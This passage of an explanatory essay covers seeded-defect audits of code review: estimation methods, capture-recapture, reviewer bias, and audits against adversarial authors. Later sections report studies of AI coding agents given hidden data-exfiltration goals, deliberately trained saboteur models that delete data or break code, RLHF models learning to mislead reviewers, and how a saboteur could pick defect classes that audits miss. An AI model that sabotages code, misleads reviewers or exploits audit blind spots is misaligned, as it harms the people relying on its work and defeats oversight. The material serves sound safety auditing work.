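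Weapons are rare in airport baggage, so airports use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The system notifies screeners that the weapon was fake if they report it, or that they missed it if they don't. The fake weapons are meant to keep screeners alert, like the artificial aircraft on SAGE's radar screens, and they also provide a score for each screener.

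The 2007 experiments give some support for this. Most attempts to make people less cautious failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept them alert when targets became rare again. However, if fictitious weapons appear more often than real ones, the score may overstate how well people would detect real weapons without the projections. An auditor who wants to know how colleagues perform on routine changes should therefore seed defects rarely, over a long period, among many clean changes.

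### Secrecy and consent

Reviewers may also search harder if they know the code contains planted defects, and most reviewers in these experiments at least knew they were looking for faults. Hiding the planting from reviewers would make an audit more like ordinary work, but it creates an ethical problem.

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether deliberately flawed changes could get past the maintainers of Linux. They sent the maintainers a few such changes without asking permission, and described the experiment in a paper accepted for a major security conference in 2021. The researchers say they warned the maintainers in time to keep the flaws out of Linux.

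Many maintainers were angry when the experiment became widely known. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, refused further contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones, so other developers had to review them again. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

Wu and Lu argued that asking for consent would have alerted the reviewers and spoiled the test. They also saw the work as a study of the review process rather than of people, and the university's ethics board accepted that it was not research on human subjects. But that process depended on people, many of them volunteers, who spent time on changes sent in bad faith and had to rely on strangers to keep the flaws out of software used by millions.

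In threat image projection, screeners know that fictitious weapons will appear, but not when. A company can similarly get its programmers' consent without revealing which changes are seeded, by telling them that some changes over the coming year will contain seeded defects and letting them decline to take part. Somebody outside the review should hold the answer key and block each seeded change before it reaches working code. Knowing about the audit may make the programmers more careful, so the measured detection rate would be slightly too high for a company that runs no such audits. If a company keeps running them, the extra care is part of its normal review and doesn't distort the rate.

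## Estimating how many real defects remain

While looking for seeded defects, a reviewer usually reports some native ones too. Harlan Mills saw that the two counts could be used to estimate how many native defects the reviewer had missed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to a report he wrote at IBM in 1972, in which he borrowed a method biologists use to count wild animals.

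### Mills's estimate

Suppose the auditor plants S defects, and the reviewer finds s of them along with n native ones. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewer should find about the same share of each. With N as the unknown number of native defects, that means n ÷ N = s ÷ S, and so

N = n × S ÷ s

McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) gives the example of a product whose testers have found 31 of 50 seeded defects and 600 native ones. The formula gives 600 × 50 ÷ 31, or about 967 native defects in all, so about 367 are still in the program.

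The numbers for a training pipeline would be much smaller. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeded defects and 7 native ones, the estimated total is 7 × 20 ÷ 14, or 10 native defects, which leaves 3 not yet found.

All seven native defects must be real. If the auditor also counted ten false reports from the reviewer as native defects, the estimate would rise from 10 to about 24. The seven must also come from the same review as the 14 seeded defects. McConnell advises planting the defects before testing begins, because the reviewer cannot find a native defect that someone has already fixed.

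### When native defects are harder to find

The estimate holds only if the reviewer finds native defects as often as seeded ones. The table gives estimates for other detection rates, based on the same seven native defects.

| Share of native defects found | Native defects in all | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 8 | 1 |
| 70% (same as seeded) | 10 | 3 |
| 35% (half as often) | 20 | 13 |
| 17.5% (a quarter as often) | 40 | 33 |

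The auditor cannot tell from the audit which row is right, because in all four the reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeded defects and 7 native ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether planted defects resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues cite a textbook in which Musa and others argue that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones, so the estimate of remaining defects comes out too low. Andrews and colleagues compared the two and found that hand-planted faults were harder to detect, which would make the estimate too high.

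Gwardys's results for torchtest2 show how large the error can be. His tool caught 78 per cent of planted bugs and five of 27 real silent ones. Mills's formula would have estimated the number of real silent bugs at 5 ÷ 0.78, or about six, instead of 27. This case is extreme because most of the real bugs were outside the tool's scope, but every reviewer's scope is limited, and the estimate leaves out native defects outside it.

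### How far chance can move the estimate

Even if the two kinds are equally easy to find, a reviewer may be lucky with one and unlucky with the other. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, compares the search to drawing balls blindfold from an urn. In the training pipeline example, the urn holds 20 red balls for the seeded defects and N white ones for the native defects. The reviewer draws 21 balls, and 14 of them are red. The probability of this result follows the hypergeometric distribution:

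P = C(20, 14) × C(N, 7) ÷ C(20 + N, 21)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability is about 13 per cent if the 7 native defects already found are the only ones, 33 per cent if there are 10, and 2 per cent if there are 20.

*Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. In this example, the urn model gives a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 20 native defects, so 0 to 13 could still be hidden. Chance alone therefore creates as much uncertainty as the possibility that native defects are twice as hard to find, and the two errors can add up.

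Isoda (1995) writes in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance* that most of the literature ignores this uncertainty. He points out that someone deciding when to stop testing needs confidence that the number of remaining bugs is below some limit, which a single best estimate cannot provide.

Suppose the reviewer finds all 20 seeded defects and 7 native ones. Mills's formula then gives an estimate of 7 native defects in total, so none remain. But if two more were hidden, there would still be a 9 per cent chance that the only defects the reviewer missed were those two. With three hidden, the chance falls to 3 per cent. The auditor can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than two remain. To rule out even one at the same confidence, the auditor would have to plant about 150 defects and the reviewer would have to find them all.

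Isoda concludes that the method requires testers to find more bugs than necessary before they can stop. He also thinks it is unusable in the last phase of testing, because the remaining bugs are ones everybody has missed, and it is very hard to seed enough bugs like them.

### Testing the assumptions

Mills's method traditionally relies on three assumptions:

- Seeded and native defects are about equally hard to find.
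- Within each type, all defects are equally hard to find.
- Defects do not interfere with one another.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, Knight and Ammann (1985) tested simple methods for seeding errors on 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written independently to do the same job. They made 408 faulty versions of these programs, each with a single seeded error. They measured how hard an error was to find by the mean time to failure, which is how long a program runs on average before it goes wrong. A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, gives the results.

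The first assumption held, at least approximately. Both the seeded errors and the programs' native errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find. This gives Mills's formula only limited support, because the formula requires both kinds to have the same average detection rate, and two groups can cover the same range with different averages. Also, mean time to failure measures how soon a running program reveals an error, which may have little to do with how easily someone reading the code would notice it.

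The second assumption failed because errors differed greatly in difficulty. This does limited harm to Mills's formula. Even if a reviewer finds nine tenths of the easy defects and half of the hard ones, the formula still works on average as long as the seeded and native defects have the same mix of easy and hard.

When the proportions of easy and hard defects differ between the seeded and native sets, the auditor can make a separate estimate for each level of difficulty, as *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* proposes. Suppose 10 of the 20 seeded defects are easy and 10 are hard, and the reviewer finds 9 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. The reviewer also finds 7 native defects, 2 easy and 5 hard. The estimates are 2 × 10 ÷ 9, or 2.2 easy native defects, and 5 × 10 ÷ 5, or 10 hard ones. That makes about 12 native defects in all, with about 5 still hidden, compared with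 3 hidden under the simple formula. This method requires a way to judge each defect's difficulty that doesn't depend on whether the reviewer found it.

The third assumption was wrong, because a seeded error occasionally corrected a native one. In a training pipeline, for example, a programmer might write "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", causing a loop to skip the last photograph. A mutation operator that swaps the two comparisons would repair the program.

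A planted edit that accidentally repairs a native defect distorts the count. If two of the 20 planted edits are really repairs and the reviewer rightly ignores them, the reviewer has found 14 of 18 seeded defects rather than 14 of 20. The estimate of native defects falls from 10 to 9, but two more return when the auditor undoes the edits. Retraining the model after each edit gives some protection, because a repair will usually leave the score unchanged or raise it.

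Despite the two failures, the summary concludes that error seeding can be useful if the statistical model takes these results into account.

### Two reviewers and no planting

An auditor can also use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of native defects without planting others. Biologists catch, mark, and release some animals, then later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. In software, the defects found by one reviewer serve as the marked animals, and the defects found by a second reviewer serve as the second catch.

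Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 defects, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the defects, her 10 imply a total of 15. In general,

N = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) ÷ finds in common

Between them, the two found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different defects, so only one should be left. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula from a table like this one:

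| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 8 | 4 |
| First reviewer missed it | 2 | ? |

If the reviewers' successes are independent, the second reviewer's finds and misses should be in the same ratio in both rows. The ratio in the top row is 2 to 1, so the missing number is 1.

When the overlap is small, a difference of one shared error changes the estimate substantially. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives the example of a program with 100 errors, in which one person finds 20 and another finds 25. If they have five in common, the estimate is exactly 100. With four in common it is 125, and with six it is 83, and no estimates between these three values are possible.

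The estimate therefore depends heavily on correctly deciding whether two reports describe the same defect. If the auditor fails to match the reports for two of the eight shared defects in the earlier example, the estimate rises from 15 to 20.

The formula divides by zero when the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. For counts of 12, 10 and 8, it gives 13 × 11 ÷ 9 − 1, or 14.9. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six estimators in simulated code inspections, varying the reviewers' ability, the difficulty of the defects and the proportion of difficult ones. Chapman's estimator was the best guide to whether a second inspection was worthwhile, and following it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

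### Reviewers who miss the same defects

Differences in difficulty distort this two-reviewer estimate much more than they distort Mills's formula. Suppose a pipeline has 20 native defects, 10 easy to find and 10 hard. Each of two reviewers has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy defect and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 9 + 1 = 10 defects, and the two have 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1² = 8.2 in common. The formula therefore gives a total of 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12. Since the reviewers have found about 12 different defects between them, the auditor would conclude that hardly any remain, when about eight do.

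The reviewers in this example work separately and never compare notes. Their results are still correlated, because both find the easy defects and both miss the hard ones. If p is the probability of finding a given defect, the estimate comes to roughly

N × (average of p)² ÷ (average of p²)

This estimate is less than N, the true number of native defects, whenever p, the probability of finding a defect, varies from defect to defect. Seeding would avoid the problem if the auditor could plant easy and hard defects in equal numbers. One reviewer would then find half of the seeded defects and 10 native ones, and Mills's formula would correctly estimate 20 native defects in total.

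In the worst case, p is zero for some defects. If the pipeline also contained 30 defects that neither reviewer could recognise, both lists and the estimate would stay the same. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* notes that people who can find only the easier errors are in effect estimating the number of easier errors.

Two copies of one language model have the same training, so if one has never learned to recognise a kind of mistake, the other will miss it too. Their reports differ only because of randomness in how they generate text. If that randomness is small and both copies report the same 12 defects, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 12 × 12 ÷ 12 = 12, which implies that no defects are left to find. Different models may also miss the same defects if they have learned from similar code.

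McConnell's advice for testers carries a similar risk. He suggests sorting defect reports into two pools and applying the formula to them. He says the split can be arbitrary, such as putting reports from certain days of the week in one pool and the rest in the other. He does require the pools to operate independently, but if the same people test on Mondays and Tuesdays, both pools will miss largely the same defects.

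Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite error. If one focuses on the data-loading code and the other on the training loop, they might find eight defects each with only one in common. The formula would then give 64 defects, even if the pipeline had only 20. An auditor who pairs a language model with an automatic checker to avoid shared blind spots may therefore far overestimate the number of defects.

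### Trials in software inspection

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on documents whose defects they already knew. They used data from two experiments in which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read requirements documents. Each of the eight versions of the documents had between 15 and 29 defects, and six to eight people had read each version independently. The researchers combined these readers into every possible team of two to six and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

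Most estimates were too low, and small teams' estimates were the least accurate. With two readers, the simple formula had a median error of −45 per cent, so it would typically estimate 11 defects in a document that had 20. Two other estimators had median errors of −36 and −52 per cent. Some methods that came closer on average occasionally made large errors, and the worst estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number.

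The results improved with four or more readers, provided the method allowed some defects to be harder to find than others. The median error was then between 5 and 16 per cent. Briand and colleagues recommend at least four readers and a method called the jackknife, which in its simplest form is

N = D + f × (r − 1) ÷ r

where r is the number of readers, D is the number of different defects they found, and f is the number that only one of them found. If four readers find 14 different defects and only one reader noticed 4 of these, the estimate is 14 + 4 × ¾ = 17. The reasoning is that defects which only one person found suggest there are others that nobody found.

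Two readers usually give an estimate about 45 per cent too low. Briand and colleagues found that multiplying by about 1.8 did not correct this reliably. It roughly tripled the variance of the estimates, and it left some documents' estimates well below the true number of defects while pushing others well above it.

These documents were not code. In one experiment on C programs, the simple formula overestimated the number of defects, which the researchers thought was because the readers had already found nearly all of them. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator, but that there was too little practical experience with capture-recapture.

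Asking the readers what share of the defects they found may work about as well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated this share for their own inspections, and the median error was zero. Individual estimates could still be far off, as long as about as many were too high as too low.

### Checking one method against the other

In a seeded-defect audit with two reviewers, the auditor can test capture-recapture on a known total. Suppose each reviewer finds 14 of the 20 seeded defects, and 13 of these are the same. The estimated total is 14 × 14 ÷ 13, or about 15. The reviewers have found 15 different seeded defects between them, so the estimate implies that none are left, although they missed five.

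If the two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of defects and their misses are independent, both should miss about 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), or about two defects in 20. If both miss five, that suggests they share blind spots, although with so few defects it could also be chance. The auditor should then not trust a formula that assumes independence to estimate the number of native defects.

He can instead treat the pair as a single reviewer and return to Mills's formula. Together they found 15 of the 20 seeded defects. If they also found 9 native defects, the estimated total is 9 × 20 ÷ 15, or 12 native defects, with 3 still hidden. This method allows for any blind spots that the seeded defects expose, but the estimate will be too low if the pair find native defects harder to spot than seeded ones.

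## What a detection rate shows about mistakes and about sabotage

If reviewers find 75 per cent of the defects that an auditor has seeded in a training pipeline, it is natural to conclude that they would find most of the real ones. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The seeded defects are like the real ones.
2. The reviewers will behave as they did in the audit.
3. The code they review will be as readable as the code in the audit.
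4. Whoever writes the code does not choose defects by how hard they are to find.

"Most" only means more than half, so the conclusion still holds if the differences are small. If differences in the defects, the reviewers and the code each cut the detection rate by 10 per cent, reviewers would still find 0.75 × 0.9³, or 55 per cent, of the real defects. If each cut it by 15 per cent, they would find 46 per cent and the conclusion would be false. An author who chooses defects can cut the rate by much more.

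### Seeded and real defects

Planted defects do not always resemble real ones. Even perfect imitations of programmers' mistakes may be easier to find than the real mistakes that reach the reviewer, because colleagues often catch the easy ones first.

Suppose reviewers find 95 per cent of easy defects, 70 per cent of moderate ones and 30 per cent of hard ones. If half of the seeded defects are easy, 30 per cent moderate and 20 per cent hard, the detection rate is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 74.5 per cent. Suppose programmers then make 1,000 mistakes in the same proportions, and an equally good colleague checks the code before the reviewers do. The colleague leaves 25 easy defects, 90 moderate ones and 140 hard ones. The reviewers would find only about 129 of these 255, or about half.

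If the mix of seeded defects differs from the mix of real ones, an auditor can largely correct for this by publishing a separate detection rate for each class of defect. Readers can then calculate the overall rate for their own mix, which they might estimate from past bug fixes. The seeded defects then only need to resemble the real ones within each class. The auditor can't correct for kinds of defect they never thought to plant, because the audit provides no rate for them.

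### Reviewers outside the audit

Reviewers in an audit may search harder than usual, because they know about the test or because defects are more common than in their daily work. They may also look for different things. *Does Order Matter?*, a 2026 study of code review, notes that earlier research found that reviews mainly concern maintainability, or how easy the code will be to change later. A reviewer who spends most days commenting on maintainability may often miss bugs that harm a trained model, even after doing well in an audit where reviewers were told to look for them.

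Seeding defects in ordinary work, much as airports do with threat image projection, solves both problems only if the defects look realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. In code, a seeded defect that looks out of place would reveal the audit to programmers.

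### The readability of the code

An auditor may use a small, tidy repository, while the pipeline that matters has grown for years. Even the order in which reviewers see files can affect the rate. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. The participants did not know that two of the files contained a seeded defect.

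One defect denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, who were entitled to it according to the comment above the code. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 people found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 did, so the odds of finding it were 64 per cent lower. For the other defect, the figures were 26 of 50 when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly three quarters of the participants thought position had not affected whether they found the discount defect.

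An auditor can avoid relying on the premise about readability by auditing the pipeline people actually use and repeating the audit after major changes.

Readability affects the detection rate, but a single audit cannot measure readability, because reviewers might find 75 per cent of the defects in clear code with subtle bugs or in tangled code with obvious ones. To measure it, an auditor needs two versions of a pipeline that train the same model, such as the code before and after a rewrite. Both versions must contain the same defects, and the same reviewers must read both kinds of code.

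A reviewer who finds a defect in one version will remember it when reading the other. To avoid this, the auditor can use two pipelines, A and B. Half of the reviewers read the original version of A and the rewritten version of B, and the other half read the rewritten A and the original B. Every defect then appears in both versions, but nobody sees it twice. Half of each group should start with the rewritten code, so that practice and tiredness affect both versions equally.

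Researchers call this a crossover design. Reading one version may still affect how someone reads the next, an effect called carryover. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) reviewed 67 such experiments and found that researchers had accounted for carryover in only about 3 per cent of cases.

Fregnan and colleagues avoided carryover by giving each person only one version. This takes more people, because the two groups may differ in skill. If a rewrite raised the chance of finding a defect from 60 to 75 per cent, and each person saw only one defect, the auditor would need about 150 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

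A language model can review both versions of a pipeline in separate sessions with nothing carried over between them, which makes the comparison much easier. The result would show how readable the code is for that model, which may differ from how readable it is for people.

Some defects will have no counterpart after a rewrite. For example, if one function replaces four copies of the same code, nobody can forget to update the fourth copy. The comparison has to leave such defects out, so it will underestimate the benefit of the rewrite. The auditor should also compare false alarms, because clearer code might only make reviewers more willing to report problems.

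### An author who chooses

Unlike a programmer who makes honest mistakes, someone who wants to damage a model can choose defects that the reviewer is likely to miss. In the example with three classes, the reviewer would catch 74.5 per cent of accidental defects, but only 30 per cent of those planted by a saboteur who used only the hard class.

The author can lower the detection rate without choosing a hard defect every time. Suppose the author deliberately chooses a share q of its defects from the hard class, and the rest follow the usual proportions. The detection rate is then 74.5 − 44.5q per cent, which falls below 50 per cent once q exceeds 0.55. The rate could also fall below 30 per cent, which is the average for the hard class, because an author might know which of its defects are hardest to detect.

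Terrorism researchers have discussed the same problem. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) distinguishes natural and engineering hazards from adversaries who can observe a defender's vulnerabilities. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how ignoring this difference can lead to a bad decision.

In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a conventional analyst would recommend protecting only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, then four times in ten he will learn that it won't and switch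 to A. Protecting against B alone then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

Suppose a company is choosing between two automatic checkers. One would raise the detection rate for moderate defects from 70 to 90 per cent, and the other would raise the rate for hard defects from 30 to 50 per cent. The first is better against accidents, because it would bring the average detection rate to 80.5 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for the second. The second is better against a saboteur who always chooses the class of defect with the lowest detection rate, because it would raise that rate from 30 to 50 per cent and the first would leave it at 30.

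Brown and Cox recommend preparing for the worst of the attacker's plausible choices. They also note that attackers may use the defender's own analysis. An auditor should therefore be careful about who sees the detection rate for each defect class, because a code author planning sabotage could use the rates to choose the class the audit is least likely to catch.

Planning for the worst case can also be too pessimistic. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year, which is hard to explain if attackers always exploit the weakest point. An attacker who targets many people has to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than it would earn. Finding out what reviewers miss also takes effort, and many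 would-be saboteurs might not bother.

This argument is weaker for an author inside one company, who has a single target and sees every day which mistakes the reviewers catch. A language model that writes much of a company's code would also have many opportunities. Repeated attempts are risky for the saboteur, because five defects from the hard class would all escape detection only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). But a discovered defect exposes the saboteur only if somebody can tell it was deliberate.

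The fourth premise can fail even when nobody intends harm. Developers often train language models on people's approval of their answers, and people may approve a wrong answer if they miss the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human approval did not make the model better at programming tasks, but it increased the rate at which people accepted wrong programs by 18.3 per cent. The effect may be smaller when reviewers have more time.

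An auditor who reports a worst-case rate needs enough defects in every class. In an audit with 50 defects, the hard class in the example would contain ten. Finding three of them gives a rate of 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 60 per cent. The lowest of many measured rates also tends to be below the true rate for its class. If the true rate were 75 per cent in each of ten classes, and each class had ten defects, there would be a better than even chance that at least one class showed a rate of 50 per cent or less. The auditor should therefore test the class with the lowest rate again with new defects.

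### Low rates and high rates

When an audit's premises fail, the real detection rate is usually lower than the audited one. Real defects may be harder to find than the seeded ones, reviewers may be less alert, the code may be messier, and the author may be hostile. A low rate in an audit is therefore strong evidence that review is weak, but a high rate is weaker evidence that the code is safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that good reviewers score above 70 per cent in nine audits out of ten, and that poor reviewers do so in four out of ten because auditors sometimes plant easy defects. Someone who initially thought good and poor reviewers equally likely should be 69 per cent confident that the reviewers are good after a high score (0.9 ÷ 1.3), and 86 per cent confident that they are poor after a low score (0.6 ÷ 0.7).

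A low detection rate can mislead if the seeded defects were unreasonably hard. The auditor can check by showing the reviewers the defects they missed. If the reviewers still cannot see why a line is wrong after an explanation, the problem is probably with the audit.

A 2026 experiment at Northeastern University produced a very low detection rate. According to *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, an account of the study in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, 107 developers each spent five hours building an online shop with one of four AI coding agents. The researchers had given every agent a hidden second goal of sending customers' personal data (invented for the experiment) to an outside address. In 83 of the 88 sessions without an automatic monitor, the developer committed the malicious code.

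The detection rate was 5 in 88, or about 6 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 per cent. In the other 19 sessions, a second language model monitored the agent and warned the developer about anything suspicious. It flagged the sabotage in 16 of them, yet the malicious code still went in 63 per cent of the time. An audit that scored only the monitor's reports would have recorded a detection rate of 84 per cent.

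The experiment covered one application and one kind of attack, and the developers' task was to build a shop rather than to review code. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a specialist would inspect a training pipeline, but much better evidence of how well developers catch sabotage when they approve an agent's changes while doing their own work. These developers would presumably have found more skilful sabotage at least as hard to catch.

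### An audit of known saboteurs

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and produce training data for later models, so a model that wanted to cause harm could damage its successors. The company therefore audits new models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of this audit on models whose intentions they knew.

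Researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs sometimes deleted data or broke code when they worked on Anthropic's projects. Two other models served as benign controls. An automated auditing agent ran about 2,100 simulated conversations with the models and wrote reports. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

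The researcher identified all five models correctly. He was more than 97 per cent sure of the saboteurs and gave each benign model less than a 50 per cent chance of being a saboteur. The automated agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Averages can therefore hide a saboteur in an audit's results, just as they can hide a low detection rate for one class of defects.

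Part of the problem was that the benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5.

Five models are too few to establish a detection rate. Someone guessing at random would classify all five correctly one time in 32, and although all three saboteurs were caught, the confidence interval for the detection rate is about 44 to 100 per cent. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so their test provides no evidence about the fourth premise. They expect a model whose harmful actions look like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, and suggest that auditors might have to study its average performance over many tasks.

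The test also examined how the code's authors behaved rather than a finished pipeline. The two kinds of audit can support each other, because a company whose reviewers often miss the hardest defects needs other evidence that the author is not trying to plant them.

Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, argues that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from an audit. Its evidence includes three exercises in which the company's methods caught most of the bad behaviour in weaker models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the overall risk was very low, but marked itself "uncertain" about the claim on hidden goals, partly because a model may recognise an artificial test.

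METR also recommended that Anthropic test its review of code changes by trying to defeat it. A seeded-defect audit with a hostile author could do this, but the auditor would need to state exactly which parts of the review it covered. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview needed a correction to make clear that a similar test of a monitoring system had covered one key component, not the whole system.

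### The rate as a target

When a company rewards reviewers for a high detection rate, or trains a model to achieve one, the rate can rise without a matching improvement in finding real defects. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) demonstrated this with a model trained to find places where a programmer used the wrong variable. The training set contained equal numbers of correct programs and programs with planted bugs.

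The model was nearly perfect on new programs with bugs planted in the same way as in its training data. When He and colleagues replaced those bugs with real ones from GitHub, the share of bugs it found fell by 56 per cent. When they also added enough correct code to make bugs as rare as they are in practice, only 3 per cent of the bugs it reported were real. The model was small by today's standards, but a stronger one can also learn the habits of whoever plants the bugs.

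Planted bugs were still useful for training. The model did best when it was trained first on planted bugs, then on a few hundred real bugs among a much larger number of correct programs. He et al. also kept each repository entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so the model could not benefit from having already seen code from the same project. An auditor who lets reviewers practise should likewise use different repositories for the practice and the audit.

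*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* tested airport screeners on weapons and other forbidden objects, half of them from the airport's own training system and half new to the screeners. An auditor could use a similar split to measure the effect of practice, seeding some kinds of defect that reviewers have practised on and some that they have not. If practice raised the detection rate from 60 to 90 per cent for familiar kinds of defect but only from 60 to 65 per cent for new ones, most of the improvement would be specific to the kinds practised.

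The new kinds of defect stop being new once somebody uses them to improve a reviewer. METR advises Anthropic to reserve some methods of testing its models and not use them to improve the models. For a seeded-defect audit, this means keeping some defects out of training and out of every decision about a reviewer's instructions. Choosing the best of 20 sets of instructions by their scores on the same defects is also a form of training on those defects. If every set had a true detection rate of 70 per cent, and their scores on 50 defects varied independently, the best score would typically be about 82 per cent. On new defects, the winning instructions would typically do no better than the rest.
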